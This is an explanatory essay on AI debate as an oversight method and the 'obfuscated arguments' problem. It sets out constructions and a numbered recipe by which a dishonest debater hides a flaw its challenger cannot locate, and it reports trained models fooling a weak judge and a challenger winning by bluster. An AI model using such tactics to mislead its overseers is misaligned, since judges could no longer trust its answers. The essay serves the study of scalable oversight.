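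### Could a rare catch pay more?

One response is to increase the penalty. If the challenger catches a lie once in N debates, the arguer could lose N points each time it is caught. Its average loss from lying would then be 1 point per debate, the same as if the challenger caught every lie and the penalty were 1 point.

Barnes and Christiano had already adopted a scoring rule that works on this principle. In their example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever debater came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training for wins would teach a model to overstate its confidence. They proposed scoring each debater by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and training for the highest average score. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about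 0.02 points higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points lower when it's false. One large loss in 50 outweighs 49 small gains, so the honest debater has the higher average score.

A loss that occurs once in 50 debates will turn up many times in an ordinary training run, but one that occurs once in a million probably won't turn up at all in 100,000 debates. Multiplying the penalty by a million doesn't make the loss more likely to occur, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model only in response to rewards it has received. The higher penalty restores the average difference in reward between honesty and lying, but it also makes the rewards far more variable. Their standard deviation is about √N, or 1,024 points for 20 splits, while the average difference is 1 point, so detecting that difference still takes on the order of N debates.

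A developer also cannot always raise the penalty without limit. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of a debate, every payoff must lie between −1 and 1. If the penalty for a rare catch uses that whole range, the reward for everything else must shrink to about a millionth, and the gap is as small as before.

Large penalties also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. With a penalty of N points and a judge who wrongly rejects one sound leaf in 1,000, an honest arguer would lose about 1,049 points per debate on average, and a dishonest one would lose about 1,050.

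## How can a false argument be built so that neither debater can locate its error?

A challenger that guesses almost never finds a single flaw in a large tree, so a dishonest arguer gains by splitting its claim into parts that the challenger can't judge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano gave the name *obfuscated argument* to an argument of this kind. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and it has these features:

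- A small number of flawed steps makes it invalid.
- It is so large that going through it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest challenger can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Such an argument does harm only if the judge can't tell it from a sound one. Sometimes an honest debater could persuade the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw in its argument. The judge could then distrust any argument for which nobody can show this. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with cases where the honest debater can't show that a flaw would have been found, perhaps because its only reason is an intuition built up from many examples.

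Irving and others had pointed out some years earlier that debate might fail where perfect play takes more computation than the debaters have. The new observation, from OpenAI's trials with physics questions, was that people debating in ordinary language could often create such a situation.

A debater can make a false argument without knowing where its error is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either.

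A dishonest arguer also has a reason to prefer errors that it can't find itself. In self-play, the two debaters are copies of one model, so the challenger can usually find any error that the arguer can. When a reader asked what happens if only the arguer knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that both debaters have the same heuristics in the theory. He thought that if the challenger can also see the arguer's reasoning or context, the arguer shouldn't be able to hide anything from it, unless the arguer is much stronger.

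### A number that supposedly has no factors

Barnes and Christiano's first example uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 bits (617 decimal digits) that a cryptography company published as a factoring challenge. A computer can quickly show that this number, n, is composite, meaning it is the product of smaller whole numbers, without finding any of them.

One such test uses a theorem of Fermat's. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. A remainder of 1 wouldn't prove that n is prime, because a few composite numbers also give 1. For a 2,048-bit number, the test takes about 2,048 squarings, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

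Suppose the arguer claims 91 is prime. If two whole numbers multiply to give 91, one of them must be below the square root of 91, which is about 9.5, so the arguer only has to defend the claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91. The arguer splits this into a claim about 2 to 5 and a claim about 6 to 9, and after two more splits each claim is about one number. The claim about 7 is false, and the judge can expose it with a single division. Because 91 is so small, a challenger can try all eight divisions in advance.

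With RSA-2048, the challenger knows from the test that the claim is false, but it can't try all the divisions. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the arguer picks a number X and claims that n has no prime factor below X and none above X. It then splits each range in the same way. Since n is the product of two primes, at most two of the ranges at any level contain a factor, and the claims about all the other ranges are true.

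As stated, this version gives the challenger one easy choice. One prime factor is smaller than the square root of n and the other is larger, so whichever side of X contains the square root must also contain a factor. The arguer can prevent this by claiming only that n has no factor up to its square root, as with 91, and splitting that range instead. The claim is then false for exactly one range at each level.

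The dishonest debater also has to choose X carefully. RSA numbers normally have two factors of about the same length, here 1,024 bits each. If X were much smaller than that, the range below it would obviously contain neither factor, and the challenger would pick the other range. Barnes and Christiano therefore specify an X for which the debaters think the two ranges are about equally likely to contain a factor.

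Even if each round halved the range, it would take about 2,048 rounds to get from all the numbers below n to a single one, or about 1,024 rounds if the arguer stops at the square root of n. Knowing the length of the factors saves the challenger only a round or two. A challenger who guessed would reach the flawed leaf about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

### Why the challenger can't do better than guess

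If a challenger could name the false range in every round, its choices would narrow the search to a single number after about 1,024 rounds. That number would be the smaller prime factor of n, and dividing n by it would give the other. Anyone with access to a fast, reliable challenger could therefore factor n quickly by playing the arguer's part and noting which ranges the challenger picked. But no known method lets ordinary computers factor a well-chosen number of this size in any feasible time, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

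The arguer needs almost no computation. In each round, it calculates a dividing point and states that neither range contains a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem as this imbalance, in which a dishonest debater whose strategy takes little computation can force its honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

The difficulty comes from how the arguer splits the claim. The same false claim, that n is prime, can also be defended in a way that is easy to refute. Suppose the arguer says that Fermat's test gave a remainder of 1 and splits the record of that calculation into halves. This wouldn't quite prove that n is prime, but an honest arguer might offer it as evidence. The challenger repeats the 2,048 squarings, compares its results at the midpoints with the arguer's, and reaches the faulty squaring after 11 rounds. An arguer that can choose between the two defences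 will therefore choose the ranges.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restates the example with many ranges at once and describes more exactly what the arguer is lying about. In its model, the debaters share a set of trained heuristics that answer a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Asked whether a particular range contains a factor of n, the heuristics return "I don't know". An honest arguer would report this, but a dishonest one writes "no factor" beside every range. Nearly all of these answers are correct, since at most two ranges contain a factor, but the arguer doesn't know any of them and is lying by claiming that it does.

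Splitting an argument doesn't shorten the debate if the challenger can't locate the error. In the post's example, an argument has t steps, each of which takes another t steps to explain to a human. If the challenger can pick out the one bad step, the debate needs only 2t steps, but otherwise it has to go through all t² steps. For t = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps compared with a million.

Barnes and Christiano used the factoring example because its hidden error is so easy to describe. They didn't think that factoring itself would defeat debate. An honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. A challenger could also multiply primes of its own and test the arguer on the products.

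### Splitting on a question that nobody can answer

Their second construction starts from any false claim F, with no number theory. The arguer picks a proposition A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. A could be "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even", which is about a digit too far out for anyone to compute. The arguer then makes two claims:

- A
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

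Together, A and "A ⇒ F" imply F. In formal logic, "A ⇒ F" is false only when A is true and F is false. F is false here, so "A ⇒ F" is true exactly when A is false. Exactly one of the arguer's two claims is therefore false, and the challenger can't tell which without knowing the digit.

The arguer can split again. To defend A, it picks another 50% proposition B and claims "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". To defend "A ⇒ F", it picks a third proposition C and does the same. The tree now has four leaves, and their truth depends on A, B and C as follows:

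| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | false | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | **false** | true | true | true |
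| false | false | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row has exactly one false leaf, and each leaf is false in two of the eight rows. If the debaters treat A, B and C as independent coin tosses, they should give each leaf a one in four chance of being false.

The arguer can split any claim P in the tree the same way, by choosing any proposition Q and replacing P with "Q ⇒ P" and "(Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P". If P is true, both parts are true. If P is false, exactly one part is false. It is the first part if Q is true and the second if Q is false. By induction, d rounds of splitting turn a false claim into 2^d leaves, exactly one of which is false.

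"Q ⇒ P" means the same as "P or not Q", and "(Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P" means the same as "P or Q". When P is false, the first reduces to "not Q" and the second to "Q", so the challenger has to settle one open question in each round to follow the error downwards. In a tree 20 splits deep, it must answer 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, and knowing that F is false doesn't help with any of them. The whole tree contains more than a million such questions, but the arguer has to think up only the 20 on the path the debate takes.

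This version isn't enough for a working debate strategy. Its leaves still contain A, B and C, which by assumption nobody can decide, so the judge can't decide the leaves either. The arguer needs propositions that are too hard to settle as a whole but break down into pieces simple enough for the judge. "There is no factor in this range" is one example, because it breaks down into single divisions. The logic alone doesn't supply such propositions. A judge might also question why an argument about F involves the digits of π.

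### The recipe in ordinary language

Barnes and Christiano describe a looser procedure for ordinary subjects, in which the propositions have to look relevant. It works for an arguer whose answer may or may not be true:

1. Pick a subclaim related to the claim in dispute. It should probably be true if your answer is right, and be about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if you are allowed to assume it, even if it is false.
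3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same with whichever of these the opponent disputes.

Suppose a change to an accounting program has made its annual report wrong. Both debaters know this because they have seen the correct figures elsewhere. The change consists of a new currency converter and the code that uses it. The arguer defends the change by claiming that the converter returns the right amount for every input, and that if it does, the report will be correct.

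If the change worked, the converter would almost certainly be right, so an honest arguer might say the same thing. Since the change doesn't work, the fault could be in the converter or in the code around it, and the challenger may not know which. If the challenger disputes the converter and the fault is elsewhere, the arguer can spend the rest of the debate truthfully defending good code. If it disputes the second claim and the fault is in the converter, the arguer can assume the converter is correct, and the code around it may well be fine on that assumption.

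Either mistake helps the arguer. Barnes and Christiano expected that after many repetitions the arguer would either be defending a true claim or have collected so many substantial false assumptions that it could easily defend a false one.

The 50% figure leaves the challenger with no reason to dispute the converter rather than the inference. If the challenger thought the converter had only a 10% chance of being right, it would dispute the converter, and if it thought the chance was 90%, it would dispute the inference. Either way, it would usually be correct. The arguer doesn't have to hit exactly 50%, though. Even if every split is 70 to 30, a challenger that always disputes the part more likely to be wrong finds a single error after 20 rounds in only about one in 1,250 debates.

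The arguer can also divide the claim so that no single subclaim matches what the challenger understands. For example, a challenger who knows the correct annual figures has decisive evidence that the change as a whole is wrong, but not that the converter is.

### Consistent doubts that don't locate the error

The 2020 rules let debaters give probabilities, so a challenger that could not locate the error could still try to report its doubts accurately. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater in this position had trouble doing even that.

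If the challenger in the eight-addition example knows that exactly one addition is wrong but not which, it should give each a 7/8 chance of being correct. But if the judge multiplies these figures as though they were independent, the chance that all eight are correct is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. The challenger then appears to give the total a one in three chance of being right, even though it is certain the total is wrong. Adding more leaves doesn't fix this, because with a single error among N leaves the figure approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. In Barnes and Christiano's own example, one of two claims must be false. The challenger gives each a 50% chance of being true, which seems to leave a 25% chance that both are true.

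They dealt with this by adding a rule they called *conditioning*. Each debater answers the arguer's later claims on the assumption that the arguer's earlier ones are correct. With two claims, the challenger says that the first is 50% likely to be true, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. For the eight additions, its answers are:

7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 0

The first addition has a 7/8 chance of being correct. If it is correct, the error must be among the remaining seven, so the second has a 6/7 chance, and so on. If the first seven are all correct, the eighth must be wrong. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives 0, which is the probability the challenger assigns to the total being correct.

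The probabilities are now consistent, but they contain no information about where the error is. Someone who knew only that one of the eight additions was wrong could have written them down. The 0 at the end means only that addition 8 is wrong if all the others are right. If the error is in addition 6, a judge who inspects addition 8 will find a correct sum.

### How often can an arguer do this?

The factoring example shows that obfuscated arguments exist, if factoring is as hard as it seems. The recipe is much broader but much less certain. Barnes and Christiano offered it as a rough description of what had worked, without a proof that it works for every false claim. Barnes has since become more doubtful about it.

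In a 2024 comment included in *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes wrote that an obfuscated argument has to meet a strict requirement, because the arguer must spread the probability of an error over a large number of leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but she suggested that it may often be hard elsewhere, and that people may be able to recognise when it is hard. If so, a judge could trust long arguments on subjects where nobody could have built an obfuscated one. She proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether anything prevents it.

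Irving replied that weak forms of the problem are probably common. They can arise whenever someone asks for the best of something. For example, an arguer asked for the shortest delivery route may hand in the best one it has found, perhaps knowing that more work would turn up a better one. The challenger may not have a better route either. But extra computation helps in this case, because a challenger with more time can often find a shorter route and show it to the judge. Irving thought one could settle such cases by checking whether the answer depends on which side has more resources.

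A challenger that tries twice as many divisions on RSA-2048 still has no partial result until it finds a factor, which gives it the full answer. Nobody has proved that such a wide gap between no result and a full answer occurs only where there is some additional structure for the honest side to exploit. Irving said such a proof would be needed to rule out the strong form of the problem.

In the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes thought it plausible that her own recipe fails for arbitrary claims under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The recipe needs a new 50% question in every round, and a debater whose knowledge is well connected may be able to answer most of the available questions. Barnes gave primality testing as an example of the favourable case. Mathematicians' concepts let them decide quickly whether a proposed lemma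 is correct, so they would know which part of a false proof to pursue, however long the proof was. They have no similar concepts for deciding which range contains a factor.

She also considered another reason the problem might be rare in practice: perhaps, for most things the debaters know, an honest debater could use a compact argument that would survive a few mistakes. She thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's, a model that has learned to translate without any translated examples. Such a model may know what a sentence means but have no short argument for it. In 2024 she had noted that lying might be hard even there, since a false translation could soon lead to contradictions. A made-up meaning for one word has to fit every other sentence containing it.

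Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less optimistic. Obfuscation emerged in OpenAI's trials without anyone planning to study it, which they take as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to use obfuscated arguments. Later experiments do little to settle this. Irving, who agreed with much of what Barnes wrote in 2025, thought that most of the studies since the original one had been too weak to detect the problem even if it existed.

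## Do such arguments arise in real debates, and can a judge recognise them?

The main evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments comes from physics debates that a small team at OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020. People played the AI systems and tried to win by any means the rules allowed. When a dishonest player found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this.

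### Physics debates with human players

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judges knew that exactly one debater was honest.

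Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about slinkies, because videos showed what the toy does but none of the debaters could easily explain why. For other questions, there turned out to be a reasonable case for a second answer. In later debates, the players could ask a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge, what the wording was supposed to mean.

In the earliest debates, the players took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. These debates didn't work reliably either. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

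By 2020, Barnes and Christiano were screening the online workers who served as judges. A worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard.

### The earlier tricks, and the rules that answered them

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could escape by not answering questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question.

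The structured format left less room for this. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters. Each then listed objections to the other's argument, and the other had to concede or contest every one. A contested objection became the subject of the next round. The debaters wrote simultaneously because the team had noticed that whoever set the framework had an advantage. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in the wrong way, say only true things within that framework, and leave the honest debater to dispute details.

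Recursion made this kind of misleading argument harder to answer, because the honest player had to pick one claim to pursue and every claim was true. So Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute the inference as well as the individual claims, by adding a question to each round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have just said. They also asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true or false, since the latter has no clear answer for a claim like "the king of France is bald".

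Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a full tub, and the dishonest player argues:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If its displacement increases, water spills over the edge.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. As the air leaves, the ice sinks lower, so more ice lies below the waterline. But this ice only takes up the space the air had filled, so the total displacement doesn't change. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the first claim is true and the second is false, and the reverse holds if it includes the air. A player who hasn't said which it means can wait to see which claim the opponent disputes, then choose the meaning that makes that claim true. The honest player could try to explain the switch in 250 characters, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work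 reliably.

Their solution was *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy was saved before the opponent chose which claim to dispute, so it can't pick the meaning that would help. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the answer is always "the ice alone", the honest debater disputes the second claim, and if it is always "the ice and the air", the first. If the answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

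Cross-examination does a similar job to the hashes in outsourced computing, which stop a server from changing its account of what was in its memory. The arguer must in effect settle its whole argument in advance, without having to write it all out. If the debaters have unbounded computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. But Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater would want its answers to be consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

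Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers used substitutes. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the round where the statement first appeared and choose again. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered the question.

### An error that the honest player couldn't find

The challenger learns what the argument is through cross-examination, but still has to work out which part is false. In one of the 2019 debates, the honest side couldn't do this.

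Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster (at the same height and with no loss of energy). This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

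The honest side could have given the perpetual-motion argument instead. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because the judge would then have to weigh one large argument against another, which recursion was meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano then built such arguments deliberately, by splitting a claim on questions that neither side can answer. As far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track, and a ball on a string.

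In one of these trees, the dishonest answer "It speeds up" is supposed to follow from the answers to two subquestions. Both answers are "yes", and each rests on further subquestions. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node. At every early split, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

One reader looked at the probabilities the honest debater had given in the ball problem. They were the same as those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and so doubted every part equally.

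### An honest argument can look just as bad

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for two other physics answers. One argument tree had about 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. At the leaf with the largest disagreement, the honest debater was about 100% confident in the claim and the dishonest debater gave it about 96%.

A judge has to be extremely confident to settle such a disagreement correctly. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.99% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater gains about 0.04 points on its opponent if the claim is true and loses about 6 points if it is false, so it comes out ahead only if the judge is at least 99.3% sure of the claim. A judge who is 98% sure, which is a lot for someone who knows little physics, would favour the dishonest debater.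 Barnes and Christiano likewise found that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

The other honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest side to lose if the debate ended at one particular node. To avoid that, the honest side would have to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in the water and buoyancy in the air.

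### What the trials didn't measure

A reader asked whether the team had shown the dishonest trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told "Not systematically". This is a serious gap, because a flaw that a tree's builders find hard to locate may be obvious to another physicist. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice. She said they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment, or established it in a way that other people should necessarily believe.

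The trees are therefore examples of what a few skilled and motivated people could write. We can't infer from them how often a dishonest debater would succeed, or how long an expert would need to refute one. They could also understate the problem, because AI systems may be better than people at constructing such arguments.

### What the judge sees

If the trees are as hard to fault as they look, the judge faces a long, complicated argument. One debater says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument. The other says that there is very probably a flaw somewhere, but can't say where. The steps the judge checks will all be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

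The debaters' roles in the RSA-2048 example from the previous section can also be reversed. An honest debater can show that the number is composite by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest opponent can reply that it knows there is a mistake in the proof but hasn't found it. In the original example, the honest debater says the same about the claim that no number in a certain range is a factor. A judge may be able to tell these two cases apart, but Barnes and Christiano pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

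The rules must still produce a verdict. If the judge trusts the arguer unless the challenger can show a flaw, as in the 2019 rules, honest arguments will win however long they are, but so will obfuscated ones. This rule is therefore complete but not sound.

Suppose instead that the judge trusts a challenger who says that there is a hidden flaw. Obfuscated arguments now lose, but so does every honest argument that is too long to check, so this rule gives up completeness. A dishonest challenger can say that there must be a mistake somewhere without knowing anything about the subject. A model trained under this rule would learn to make that objection to every enormous argument, whereas under the first rule it would learn to write such arguments.

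| | Honest argument, too long to check | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trusts the arguer | accepts it (right) | accepts it (wrong) |
| Judge trusts the challenger | rejects it (wrong) | rejects it (right) |

If the judge called a draw, a dishonest debater could force one on any question by making its argument long enough. The judge could instead decide by how plausible the conclusion seemed before the debate, but then the debate would not affect the decision.

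### Can the honest debater say that the argument looks suspicious?

A judge could escape this choice if obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two, but honest arguments can have them too. The first is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect the reasons anyone came to believe its conclusion. An honest argument may not either, because an expert may have to leave out the shortcuts and instincts that led to the answer. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every part being right, a fault the honest trees shared.

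A reader objected that an honest debater who found an argument suspicious could argue that its opponent had built the argument to hide its flaw, rather than search for the flaw. Barnes and Christiano replied that this was the obvious next step, and that an expert might well find the argument suspicious, but that the expert has to explain why in a way the judge can follow. The expert's reason may be only a feeling, based on solving many physics problems, that this approach will get messy and another will be cleaner.

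In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater says that a certain problem is better solved by working out the energies than by adding up the forces, because using energies has worked better on the problems it has seen. The other says that using forces has worked better. Neither has a step-by-step argument, and the judge has no such experience.

In principle, they could debate this recursively. The first debater would split all the problems it has ever seen into two halves and claim that the energy method did well on each, and its opponent would pick a half to dispute. But this claim tree has a leaf for every past problem, and the debaters don't remember how each one went, only the instinct they formed from them. So a debate about whether an argument is suspicious can end with another argument that neither side can check.

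The objection is stronger in fields where people can explain which approaches tend to work. Barnes said that a mechanics argument built out of forces might look a bit fishy to her, because energy arguments are generally simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An honest debater could perhaps teach a judge a rule of thumb for mechanics. Barnes and Christiano thought debate probably wouldn't work very well for knowledge that comes from patterns in large amounts of data.

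### Debates between language models

Researchers can now run such debates with language models and train the models on the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind with stronger models and harder questions. The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

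The arguer writes a solution, and the challenger, which is the same model with different instructions, writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the arguer's final answer is correct. The debaters split the reward according to the votes, so an arguer that wins six of the eight gets 0.75 and the challenger gets 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the arguer with no challenger, so the judge saw only its solution. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a third set of runs, where they rewarded the arguer directly for being right.

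| Source of the arguer's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critique | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Critiques therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain was only about two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that a challenger kept the arguer's accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without one, the arguer learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Stable accuracy would be valuable where nobody knows the correct answers, because a developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

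However, these debates were not recursive, because the challenger criticised the whole solution in one turn and nobody split a claim or narrowed the dispute. In some runs the arguer could also reply, which helped when the judge was even weaker. The judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning. The experiment also did not test for hidden errors. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for a challenger to read in full, so a challenger that knows the answer is wrong has a fair chance of finding out why.

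The results are more informative about the choice of default verdict. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques became much longer, and the challenger soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. In effect, the judge had started to trust the challenger by default. The arguer's accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this.

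Even with the limit, the challenger relied partly on bluster. It pointed out specific mistakes when there were any, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if the challenger lies, because the developer keeps only the arguer's opening answer after training. They are more concerned that a challenger with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle flaw. This would matter more in debates about long arguments, where a flaw may take longer to explain.

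A judge can also become less accurate while the arguer improves. Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment that another group ran at about the same time. In that experiment, an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, debated easier mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge. The arguer's accuracy rose during training, even though the challenger was learning to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why the other group weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The other group's experiment also used critiques of a complete solution.

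Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate on code, logic and mathematics problems with "consultancy", in which a single model presents its case to the judge unopposed. Debate did better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. According to Kenton and colleagues, the challenger in these debates also had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. An obfuscated argument would defeat even a challenger that meets this condition, as in the RSA-2048 example. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with a protocol in which the challenger gives probabilities instead.

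To test for the problem directly, researchers would need false arguments whose conclusions the challenger can reject on other grounds, but whose errors it can't find in the time it has. They would also need honest arguments of the same length, so that a judge couldn't succeed by distrusting every long argument. They would have to train the arguer to produce the false arguments, since Barnes thought even people would need practice.

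## Can the honest debater win by demanding the full argument or by testing its opponent?

An obfuscated argument takes little work to make because the arguer states only the claims on the path the debate takes, while a challenger must check every leaf to be sure of finding the flaw. Researchers have tried to remove this advantage by making the arguer write out every leaf in advance, and by letting the challenger test whether the arguer knows the answers it has given.

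### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped recursion in a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. The debaters start from an agreed program, which can be a plan in ordinary language with some steps that need human judgement.

1. The arguer carries out the program and writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier results that this step depends on.
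3. The judge reads only that step and those results. If the step is wrong, the challenger wins the debate, and otherwise the arguer wins.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so the arguer records a prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. With 400 studies, a developer would need 400 expert opinions to check every prediction. In the debate, the expert looks only at the study that the challenger disputes.

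For a program of T steps, whichever debater is honest can win with about T log T computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. That is little more than it takes to run the program. The judge answers at most one question, however large T is. If the arguer's final answer is wrong, the honest challenger runs the program itself and compares its record with the arguer's. At the first place where they differ, the arguer's step doesn't follow from the results before it, and the judge can see this.

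The program is fixed before the debate, so a dishonest arguer can't choose how to split the claim. It may be allowed to propose a solution, such as a different plan for the caffeine review, but the agreed program then checks it step by step. To argue range by range that RSA-2048 has no factors, the arguer would have to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. It could write out a tree with a million leaves, but the challenger could read them all with about the same effort.

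Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate after training, without a human judge. The user relies on the arguer's answer only if the challenger points out no flaw. They acknowledge that their theorems may assume more ability than AI systems have, because the debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. They also do not settle what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions.

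### When people don't all give the same answer

Experts often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in a second version of the protocol, the arguer states the probability that a person would say yes. Suppose it gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If the challenger disputes this, a number of human raters answer the question, and the arguer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, the debaters draw a yes or a no at random with the stated probability and continue. Each contributes a random number to the draw, so neither can control the result alone.

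Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the program's final result may change by at most K points. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K², so the protocol saves human work only if K is much smaller than √T.

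Strictly conjunctive arguments don't meet this condition. For example, a contract of 1,000 clauses might be acceptable only if a rater approves every one. If the chance of approval for each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 pass falls from 100% to 37%. K is therefore at least 632, while √1,000 is about 32, and having people read the whole contract would take less work.

With the constants used in the proof, settling one dispute takes nearly 20 million human answers even when K = 1. That number doesn't grow with the length of the program, as the theorem guarantees, but no developer could pay for that many answers. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in proofs of this kind, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer has different ones.

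### Winning honestly while passing on a hidden message

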